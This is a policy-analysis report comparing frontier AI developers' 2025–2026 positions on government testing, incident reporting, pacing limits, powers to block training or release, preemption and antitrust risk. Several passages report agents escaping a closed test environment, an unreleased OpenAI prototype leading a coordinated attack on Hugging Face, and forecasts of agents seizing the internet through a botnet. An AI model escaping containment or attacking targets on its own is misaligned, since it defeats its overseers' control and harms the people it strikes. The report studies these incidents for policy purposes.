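Anthropic's proposal partly covered internal models. Developers' risk reports would have to include any internal models substantially riskier than their public ones. Anthropic also defined catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing or using a model, as well as from deploying it.

It is less clear whether the agency could stop a company from using a model internally. The remedies apply to "deployment", and elsewhere the framework refers to models that a developer "deploys internally", so a regulator could argue that a ban on deployment covers use by the company's own staff. But a developer could reply that Amodei described the power as applying to releases. None of the listed remedies would stop a training run.

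This gap mattered within weeks. The main model in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face that July was an unreleased prototype, so a power to block releases could not have stopped it.

### Why OpenAI refused

OpenAI's June blueprint denied CAISI a veto, but the company wrote that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI development, and that democracies should make such choices through their political processes. CAISI would supply the information for those choices. The blueprint left open what additional powers elected officials might want once they had that information.

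OpenAI gave two reasons that are relevant to a veto. It wanted several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper", and it did not want evaluations to discourage iterative deployment, which means releasing models in small steps and learning from how people use them. The second reason has some merit, because a company that needed approval for every step might save up its improvements for one big release, which could be riskier. But OpenAI's thresholds for re-evaluating updated models could also limit how often a veto applied.

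A commentator whom Mowshowitz quoted pointed out that it was unclear what should happen if tests suggested a model was unsafe. OpenAI wanted companies to face "enforceable consequences" for breaking their safety obligations and to remain liable for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology thought liability would give the rest of the plan its force, but noted that OpenAI had stated it only as a principle, which policymakers would have to turn into a workable standard. So under OpenAI's position in 2026, as under Anthropic's in 2024, the law would punish a company for a catastrophe but not stop it from taking the risk.

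OpenAI had rejected a formal government veto, but the government still became involved in its release decisions in late June, when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6. Politico, quoted by Semafor, described the result as an "open-ended and confusing regulatory landscape".

### From stopping releases to slowing development

During the summer, the debate moved from releases to pacing, which means limiting how fast model capabilities advance so that safeguards can keep up. In July, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter about pacing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists the letter among the calls that OpenAI's later proposals built on. The letter did not bind the signatories' employers, but staff have some influence because these companies compete hard for researchers. Amodei has described asking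 new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He thought this almost always made the other companies more interested in that practice.

OpenAI changed its position on September 9. Lehane wrote that governments should establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". He said developers should slow the growth of capabilities if they could not otherwise meet some of these standards. This went further than the June blueprint, because a rule about development would apply before a model was ready for release. He also thought developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behavior (pursuing goals in ways that violate human intent) and show that their safeguards worked.

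Lehane still recommended the June blueprint as the path to a federal law, and he did not propose an enforcer. In the meantime, OpenAI would slow or stop its own work when it could not make a system safe enough, as its internal preparedness framework required. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed using common measurements and incident reporting to link national and international standards. Altman argued for shared standards before the UN Security Council.

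Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published his own plan on September 12. It had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who would have access like an employee's and check whether the company kept its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult.
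3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while recognizing how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. Without them, competitors would find it hard to tell whether a company had slowed down. Amodei stressed that pacing meant giving developers time to make models safe and evaluators time to confirm that they had done so, rather than halting training.

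Amodei also explained why he had not favored slowing down in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so studying how to align them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could learn from how their models failed, and he thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

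### Amodei's five legislative principles

The September essay was vague about the law. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered an early outline of legislation with five principles. Michael Parekh, a technology analyst, summarized them in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026):

1. **Risk assessment:** Developers would have to assess a frontier model whenever they started training it or using it internally, as well as when they released it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
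2. **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** Outside evaluators would work inside each company, much as bank supervisors do.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement:** Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop the next one.
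5. **Pacing the frontier:** A model that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security could not go ahead to training or deployment.

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The largest change from Anthropic's June framework was the power to block training. This closed a gap, because a model can escape or be stolen before it is released. Amodei also asked for a defined administrative process, to avoid what he called arbitrary and secretive decisions.

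In September, according to Parekh, Amodei had suggested two ways to pace frontier development. The government could limit the computing power that companies used for capabilities research, or it could block models that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. By November Amodei preferred thresholds, because they reward a company for making its model safer and a computing limit does not. But a computing limit would be easier to check, since counting chips is simpler than deciding whether safeguards match a model's abilities.

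### How much would the 60- to 90-day wait slow AI down?

The wait would not stop research, because staff could go on using the previous model. Its cost depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one. Work that would have taken 75 days with the new model takes 90 days with the old one, so a 90-day wait costs the company 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait costs 45 days. The figures below extend this hypothetical to other cases:

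| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The proposal has the advantage that its rule slows research only a little while each model improves research modestly, and much more if AI starts to drive its own development. The rule also limits how fast that process can go. If every model has to wait before helping to build its successor, a 60-day wait allows at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four.

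Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, which starts after it trains each model that advances the frontier. Staff may still use the new model for safety and security work then. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, so it would hardly limit recursive self-improvement. It is more useful as a trial of whether a company can separate research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, when the same experiment often does both.

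The phrase "significantly more capable" also leaves room for evasion, because a developer could improve its model in many steps, each too small to trigger the wait. Comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor, would solve most of this problem.

### OpenAI's memo of November 30

Hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a shorter one for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that keeping people in control was a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

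The memo's two principles are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman said in an accompanying statement that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human capabilities grew (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

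OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

Perplexity is a single number that companies can compare if they test their models on the same text and calculate the score in the same way. But it is only indirectly related to danger. A limit based only on perplexity would treat two models alike if they predicted text equally well, even if one was far better at hacking because its developer had given it more practice. Altman and Brockman seem to have recognized that one number was not enough, since they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

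Constantin noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but described an agreement among AI labs rather than a law. OpenAI had not withdrawn its call for mandatory federal rules, but it had not connected those rules to the limits in the memo.

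### What each company accepted by December 2026

The table separates what each company would accept in law from what it had left to its own choice.

| | Anthropic, in law | Anthropic, voluntarily | OpenAI, in law | OpenAI, voluntarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Government can block or reverse it | Has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | CAISI must evaluate the most capable models but cannot block them | Will not deploy systems it cannot adequately safeguard |
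| Internal use | Risk assessment at the start, and a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps develop the next | A 14-day wait | Periodic outside assessments and a duty to monitor for misaligned behavior | Introduced an alignment test for its Astra model before wider internal use |
| Training | Government can block it | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks | No power to block it | Paused training of its most capable models in September |
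| Pace | An agency enforces capability thresholds | Calls its current steps experiments | Governments set shared rules on slowing or stopping, with no named enforcer | Proposes limits agreed among labs |

Anthropic's position in the table combines its June framework with Amodei's November outline, and neither is a finished bill. The outline is less precise than the framework about how the agency would use its powers. For example, it leaves unclear whether the four violations still limit the agency's discretion. Those violations depend largely on finished evaluations of deployed models, so they would not work for a model still early in training.

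The voluntary steps have set both companies back. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November until at least January. Amodei said the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not responding to a security incident. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI said its September pause, which followed an agent's escape from a closed test environment, came "at a real competitive cost".

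Still, a company can reverse a voluntary step at any time. Amodei called Anthropic's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, and OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are sufficient. Only the measures in the "in law" columns would bind a company that changed its mind.

### The reasons they gave for changing

Amodei said in June that the evidence had changed. In 2023 and 2024, he argued, nobody knew exactly how AI's dangers would appear or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Disclosure would produce the evidence needed to write better rules later. He thought the exceptional hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had now shown that frontier AI was a matter of national security, and that biological risks might soon follow.

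This is only partly consistent with what Anthropic wrote in 2024. By June 2026 the dangers were less hypothetical, but best practices had not advanced as much, and there were still few independent evaluators. Amodei had evidently concluded that waiting for better methods was now riskier than acting with imperfect ones.

In September he gave two more reasons for slowing development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. The damage was small, but he thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is speculative, but the attack did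 show that capable agents could coordinate against targets nobody had given them.

OpenAI's reasons were similar. Lehane cited the abilities of its Astra model, early evidence that AI was speeding up research, and an essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki calling for "extreme caution". OpenAI's agents could already complete some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. Lehane did not consider this recursive self-improvement, but he thought it showed where AI was heading. He put less emphasis on the Hugging Face attack than Amodei did.

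Both companies also argued that no developer could slow down alone for long. OpenAI wanted shared rules so that cautious labs would not fall behind. This is a good argument for rules that apply to everyone, but not for leaving them without an enforcer, because a company that breaks an unenforced agreement gains the most when all the others keep it.

### Are the powers too weak?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of the legislative outline but rejected Amodei's underlying view that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thought this might be true of current systems but considered even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also objected that when Anthropic competes at the frontier to set a good example, it encourages others to race too.

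If Mowshowitz is right, the proposed agency could do everything asked of it and still approve a disastrous model, because nobody would know which safeguards were sufficient. Amodei allowed for part of this in June, when he wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than airplanes, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. But he did not want to get ahead of the evidence, and in November he still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

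Critics were harsher about OpenAI's memo. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is slightly unfair, because a requirement to demonstrate safeguards before each threshold would be a real limit if someone enforced it. But he has a point, since the memo's limits can always rise and have no starting value. Landymore mocked Altman for voicing fears he was in a position to act on. OpenAI can answer that acting alone would put it at a disadvantage, but it could have proposed a first limit without any competitor's agreement.

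### Are they too broad?

Amodei's outline also had opponents who wanted less regulation. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Parekh pointed out that combining the power to block training with capability thresholds would create something close to a license to train. This is probably the most far-reaching part of the outline. An agency could stop a company from building a model it judged too capable for its safeguards, even when there was no imminent danger.

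The agency would also have to decide with poor information. It can test a finished model, but before training starts it can only predict what the model will be able to do, and the best predictions will come from the developer. If the prediction is wrong, the agency could block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. It could reduce this problem by letting training begin and testing the model at intervals, with the power to stop the run if the model crossed a threshold. This would make more use of the evaluators embedded in the company.

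Political abuse is a more serious worry. An administration that can stop a training run has enormous power over the company. Semafor noted in June that the Trump administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military's use of its AI while also blocking foreign nationals from its most advanced systems. This does not show that the restriction was retaliation, but it does show why a developer would want equal treatment and quick access to a court. Even those safeguards have limits, because a company only a few months ahead of its competitors could lose its lead before it wins its case.

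Waiting could also shrink the American lead over China, which Amodei put at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In the hypothetical above, a 90-day wait loses 45 days if each new model doubles the speed of research. Four such waits in a year would lose about 180 days, roughly the smaller of his two figures. The real loss would probably be smaller, because few models would double research speed and Chinese developers often learn from American ones. Amodei proposed slowing China as well, through tighter export controls on chips. Mowshowitz agreed that the US was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That argument depends more on the export controls working as the waits get longer.

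## Where did Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI stand?

Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily agreed to let the US government test their models, and in June 2026 Meta said it hoped to do the same. There is no sign that any of the five companies asked Washington for a duty to report incidents or a plan for AI emergencies. Between 2024 and 2026, none of them proposed giving the government the power to stop a model, although Elon Musk, who founded xAI, personally supported a bill that contained such a power. In 2025 the European Union asked developers to accept fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and Meta was the only one of the seven companies compared here to refuse.

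### Five different businesses

OpenAI and Anthropic make nearly all their money from AI models, through subscriptions and usage fees. Of the other five, xAI is the most similar because it sells subscriptions to its chatbot, Grok, though it is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising. Google also sells its Gemini models through its large cloud business. Meta became known in AI for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download and run.

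Microsoft sells business software and cloud computing. Amazon is best known as a retailer, but its cloud division has been its most profitable business. Both companies offer other developers' AI models on their clouds as well as their own.

### What they told the White House in 2025

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), its 12-page submission to the AI Action Plan consultation, has one sentence on threat intelligence. Google wrote that "expanded threat sharing with industry" would help disrupt attacks on AI systems and attackers' use of AI. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it did not ask for classified information.

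Google said more about testing. It wanted the government to be able to evaluate frontier models in areas where officials have unusual expertise, such as cybersecurity and CBRN weapons. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department and NIST would create voluntary evaluations, write security guidelines and help a private testing industry develop.

Google's most distinctive request was an international norm of "home government" testing, which it summed up as "test once, run everywhere". A developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of national security tests, and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own tests.

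Google's norm would save a lot of scarce expert time but remove a useful check. In 2024, for example, CAISI and UK AISI disagreed about o1's hacking ability. Under the norm, Britain would normally have accepted the American result. CAISI would also have to test most of the world's leading models with a much smaller staff than UK AISI's.

Other governments would also have to trust CAISI's independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the center, by then renamed CAISSI, were answering informally to a White House office.

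Google's submission contains no request about incident response. Its closest passage, on legal responsibilities, argues that the companies deploying a model are often better placed than its developer to monitor it after release. This holds for a faulty customer-service chatbot, but much less for a model that escapes during testing, before anyone else has deployed it.

The other submissions seem to have concentrated on different subjects. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, a trade publication's summary, the main requests were these:

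- **Amazon** wanted more energy infrastructure, AI training for workers, international standards and greater government use of AI and the cloud.
- **Meta** wanted the government to leave downloadable models unrestricted and use them wherever possible.
- **Microsoft** wanted a modern power grid, access to public data, laws against deepfake fraud, and the use of AI in defense and cybersecurity.

None of these is a request for a threat-intelligence channel, government testing or an incident-response plan. But PYMNTS covered only the highlights, so this is weak evidence that the companies never raised those subjects. Amazon had a similar emphasis in its later statement on the finished Action Plan, writing that to keep its lead the US "must prioritize" energy and infrastructure for data centers. The PYMNTS roundup did not include a submission from xAI.

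Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also spoke jointly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose comment asked the government to keep investing in the science of AI security and safety. The Forum called that science "still nascent", with many open questions about how to test advanced models. The four companies had joined the Forum's agreement to share threat information with each other. xAI was not a member, so it was outside the main channel its competitors had built.

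### A common test in Europe

Submissions are hard to compare because each company chose its own subjects. Responses to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, are easier to compare because every developer had to respond to the same text. Companies can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

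Under that chapter, a developer has to send a first report to the European Commission's AI Office within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved in a serious incident:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
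| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then has to update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. The reports should include relevant data on near misses, but a near miss alone does not require a report.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. By signing, Anthropic and OpenAI accepted a five-day deadline in Europe for reporting stolen model weights. Anthropic later proposed a 15-day deadline for the US, in June 2026, and OpenAI later proposed a US blueprint with no deadline.

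The difference could have mattered after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have expired on July 25 and a 15-day deadline on August 4. It is debatable whether the code covered an attack by an unreleased prototype. Any report would have gone to Brussels, not an American agency.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. On emergencies, then, xAI accepted the same commitments as the companies that signed everything.

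Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some merit on incident reporting, since the act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and the code adds specific deadlines. But those deadlines make the first complaint less convincing, because a company with five days to report a breach knows what the rule requires, while it might have to argue in court over what counts as "undue delay".

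Google signed the code reluctantly. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the act and the code could slow AI in Europe and that some requirements might expose trade secrets. A few months earlier, Google had urged the US government to oppose the kind of disclosure rules the EU was considering.

These signatures are better evidence of what the companies would tolerate than of what they wanted. The AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs, and signing gives the others a simpler way to prove they comply. None of the five is known to have asked Congress to copy the European deadlines.

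### Testing agreements, and Meta's delay

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI would test models before release and could keep studying them afterwards. The agreements allow testing on classified systems and the sharing of information, and experts from other agencies may take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

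So all three companies accepted in practice much of what Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for in 2025. The announcement did not mention any power for CAISI to delay a release.

Microsoft signed an agreement with UK AISI at the same time and, of the five companies, explained most clearly in public why it wanted government testers. It argued in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that it could test many things alone, but that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by such institutions and the agencies they work with. This is a good argument, particularly for nuclear and biological weapons.

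Microsoft and CAISI also planned to develop test methods and datasets together. Their plan would bring in engineers who know how such systems fail, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's plan for measuring recursive self-improvement.

Meta was slower to sign a testing agreement. Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported on June 23 that the Trump administration had been emailing Meta to ask for access to its models. It described Meta as the only major American developer without such an agreement. Meta replied that it shared the administration's goals, was working through the details and hoped to sign soon.

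The agreements that CAISI announced in August 2024 and May 2026 did not include Amazon. If Meta was the only major developer without an agreement, either Amazon had an unannounced one or the report did not count Amazon as a major developer.

### Meta and downloadable models

Testing before release matters most for downloadable models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. A power to restrict models already in use, like the one Anthropic proposed, would have little effect on them, so governments would have to rely mainly on a power to block their release.

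Meta opposed restrictions on open models in its 2025 submission. According to PYMNTS, it argued that such limits would let authoritarian countries fill the gap, and that open models are more secure and easier to adapt for national security work.

The attack on Hugging Face somewhat supports Meta's argument. Hugging Face analyzed the attack with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from a Chinese company. American restrictions would not have removed GLM-5.2 from the internet, but they might have left defenders with fewer alternatives.

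But the same openness helps attackers. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *AI leaders beg* that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customize until few guardrails remain. Meta's argument is strongest for models no more dangerous than those already available, and much weaker for a model that would be the first to help someone make a pathogen, because no foreign equivalent would exist to take its place.

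In a public letter in July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He left that decision with Meta and did not suggest that a government should have a say in it.

### Would any of them let a government stop a model?

In a 2025 passage on foreign regulation, Google wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". The power to block training that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 would be such a checkpoint.

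Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, sounded more open to government involvement by then. VandeHei and Allen reported that he endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) added in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the pact should cover disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. This may be the closest a Google leader has come to supporting an incident-reporting system. But Hassabis endorsed a general principle, and wrote that he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right".

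Microsoft had once gone much further. In its May 2023 policy paper, *Governing AI*, it proposed that a new agency license the most capable models, which would let the agency stop a model by refusing it a license. It is unclear whether Microsoft still wanted this three years later. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of its AI division, told Axios around the start of December 2026 that "there is no path forward without regulation", but it is not clear from the quotation which regulation he meant.

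Musk has the longest record of supporting such powers. In August 2024 he wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047, even though the bill would have applied to xAI. The bill still allowed enforcement before harm occurred, which Anthropic disliked. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill.

In September 2026 Musk backed the direction of Amodei's first essay on pacing, according to VandeHei and Allen. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) listed Musk, Amodei and Altman among technology leaders seeking more government oversight. Musk's later position is less specific than his support for SB 1047, because backing an essay's direction does not commit xAI to any particular rule.

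Seventeen days after the essay, on September 29, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed too. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists no one from Microsoft or Amazon among the signatories, though Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, met Trump that day.

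The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", asks each company to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. It acknowledges that these steps might one day become law. As described, though, the auditors would report to the company's own directors, so the government could still be the last to learn of a problem.

Zuckerberg was comfortable with audits, though *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that he had distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown. But Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July open letter on pacing, as had Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for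 pacing AI. The signatures show serious support for the idea inside both companies, although it was not company policy at either.

Europe already has a version of the power that these companies avoided proposing. From August 2026, the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses. The rule applies to any of the seven companies that offers such a model in the EU, including Meta.

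### The seven developers compared

The table gives each developer's position as of early December 2026. "None known" means that no public request has been found. This is more certain for Google than for the other four, because Google's row is based on its full submission.

| Developer | Threat-intelligence channels | Government testing | Incident response | Authority to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
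| Anthropic | Two-way channels, classified and unclassified | Mandatory outside evaluators, whom a government agency might replace | Reports within 15 days, plus stockpiles and drills; signed the EU deadlines | Yes, for both release and training |
| OpenAI | Classified intelligence for companies in a voluntary partnership | Mandatory CAISI evaluation before release | Duty to report incidents with deployed models and to notify victims; signed the EU deadlines | No veto for CAISI; shared rules on slowing or stopping, with no named enforcer |
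| Google | More threat sharing, with no details | Voluntary tests that other countries would accept; CAISI agreement | None known in the US; signed the EU deadlines | Opposed checkpoints on model development in 2025 |
| Microsoft | None known; shares with competitors through the Forum | Voluntary; CAISI and UK AISI agreements | None known in the US; signed the EU deadlines | Proposed licensing in 2023; called for unspecified regulation in 2026 |
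| Meta | None known; shares with competitors through the Forum | Hoped in June 2026 to sign a voluntary agreement | None known in the US; refused the EU deadlines | Opposed restrictions on downloadable models |
| Amazon | None known; shares with competitors through the Forum | Joined the Forum's request for investment in testing science; no announced CAISI agreement | None known in the US; signed the EU deadlines | None known |
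| xAI | None known | Voluntary; CAISI agreement | None known in the US; signed the EU deadlines | No company proposal known; Musk supported SB 1047 and the direction of Amodei's essay |

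## What did developers want in return, and what limits did they set?

In March 2025 OpenAI offered to cooperate voluntarily with the government in exchange for relief from state AI laws, protection from liability and an easier route to government contracts. By June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic would accept a federal law replacing state laws only if it was strong, though they disagreed about how strong it had to be. Both companies had also urged the government to buy far more AI, but Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In response, the Defense Department threatened to compel the company to supply them, then excluded it.

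### OpenAI's 2025 bargain

Lehane put the first proposal in OpenAI's letter to the White House under the heading of preemption, which means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A company that joined the voluntary partnership would get easier contracting, protection for the information it shared, and fewer barriers to its own national security work. It would also get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models.

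OpenAI justified its request for preemption by pointing to the 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had already introduced in 2025. That figure overstates the problem OpenAI proposed to solve, because it includes AI bills of every kind and most state bills never become law. The preemption OpenAI wanted covered only frontier model security, and the only example OpenAI gave was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in September 2024.

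OpenAI's proposed bargain also favored the companies. Participating companies would have received legal protection, but OpenAI did not propose a minimum amount of information or testing they had to provide to keep it. The main benefit was preemption, which the White House could not have granted because, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, it would take an act of Congress.

Anthropic's letter asked for many of the same things but did not make them depend on relief from state law.

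### Stricter terms in 2026

OpenAI's position had changed considerably by June 2026. In its blueprint, OpenAI described "reverse federalism", in which states develop similar laws first and Congress then adopts them nationally. It wanted Congress to start from the laws of California, New York and Illinois and add to them. Once the national framework was in place, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still make their own rules on matters such as child safety, electricity and the environment.

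OpenAI also wrote that the law should not provide "blanket safe harbors". A safe harbor protects a company from legal liability if it meets a specified condition, such as passing a test. OpenAI's wording does not rule out narrower protections, and it did not say whether it wanted any.

The timing of preemption is also unclear. If it began as soon as the law passed, states could lose the power to add their own safeguards years before CAISI was ready to start its mandatory evaluations. The loss would be small at first, because the federal law would include much of what state laws already required. It would matter more if a new danger appeared and Congress was slow to act.

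Anthropic set a higher bar, writing that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime matched or exceeded "the strongest measures" in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, preemption should cover only the functions Congress had expressly chosen to take over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks. Anthropic wanted to prevent courts from concluding, as they sometimes do in other fields, that Congress had regulated AI so thoroughly that states had no room left to act, even though the law did not say so.

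It also wanted people to keep their right to sue under state law. Complying with the federal rules would not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or even a presumption that it had behaved properly.

Suppose that someone uses a model to help poison a city's water supply, and the victims sue the developer for negligence in a state court. The developer had passed every federal test. The companies' terms would affect the case differently:

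| Terms | Could the victims sue? | Would passing the tests protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Uncertain, if the developer had joined the partnership | Possibly, through unspecified liability protections |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Probably, since developers would stay accountable for severe harms | Not through a blanket safe harbor, but narrower protection is possible |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes | Not automatically, though the developer could cite the tests as evidence of care |

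Anthropic's terms are better for victims, and they keep some pressure on a developer after it has passed its tests. But they give companies less certainty, and certainty is the main argument for preemption. Different state deadlines for reporting incidents are only a nuisance, because a developer can follow the strictest one. Congress would have a much better reason to step in if state laws contradicted each other.

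Both companies accepted preemption on conditions, but the same bill might not satisfy both. A law that copied OpenAI's blueprint would give no agency the power to block a model, so it would probably not meet Anthropic's conditions, although Anthropic left some doubt by presenting that power as a range of options.

### Why safety talks carry legal risk

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay or limit products is a classic example. If the leading developers all promised to hold back their next models for 60 days, their customers would have to keep using older models, and a court might decide that the companies had illegally agreed to restrict output.

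The potential damages are large because customers who win can recover three times their losses. If a court valued the delay at $5 for each of 10 million subscribers, for example, the companies would owe $150 million.

Good intentions are not a reliable defense in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, ruling that competitors may not agree to restrict competition because they think it is too dangerous.

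The antitrust risk depends on what the companies discuss. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak carries little risk, and members of the Frontier Model Forum were already doing so under rules designed to comply with antitrust law. Discussing release dates or the size of the next training run is riskier, and agreeing to slow down is the riskiest. Companies have much more freedom to ask the government for a law together, because courts generally protect joint lobbying. So the pacing legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026 is legally safer for developers than the agreement among labs that Altman and Brockman described the same day.

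In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked for "legal certainty" so that developers could collaborate on safety by sharing threat intelligence, evaluation methods, lessons from incidents and best practices. It did not include limits on the pace of development. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Companies can compare testing methods without a waiver, but they would take a real antitrust risk if they agreed to limit the pace of development without one.

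### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

The subscribers face a difficult standard. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors is not enough to sustain such a case, and that plaintiffs need facts that suggest an actual agreement. Several executives saying similar things in public could just mean that they had noticed the same dangers. But an executive who announces that his company would slow down if its rivals did too comes close to making them an offer. Even if the lawsuit fails, it may make company lawyers more cautious about what executives say.

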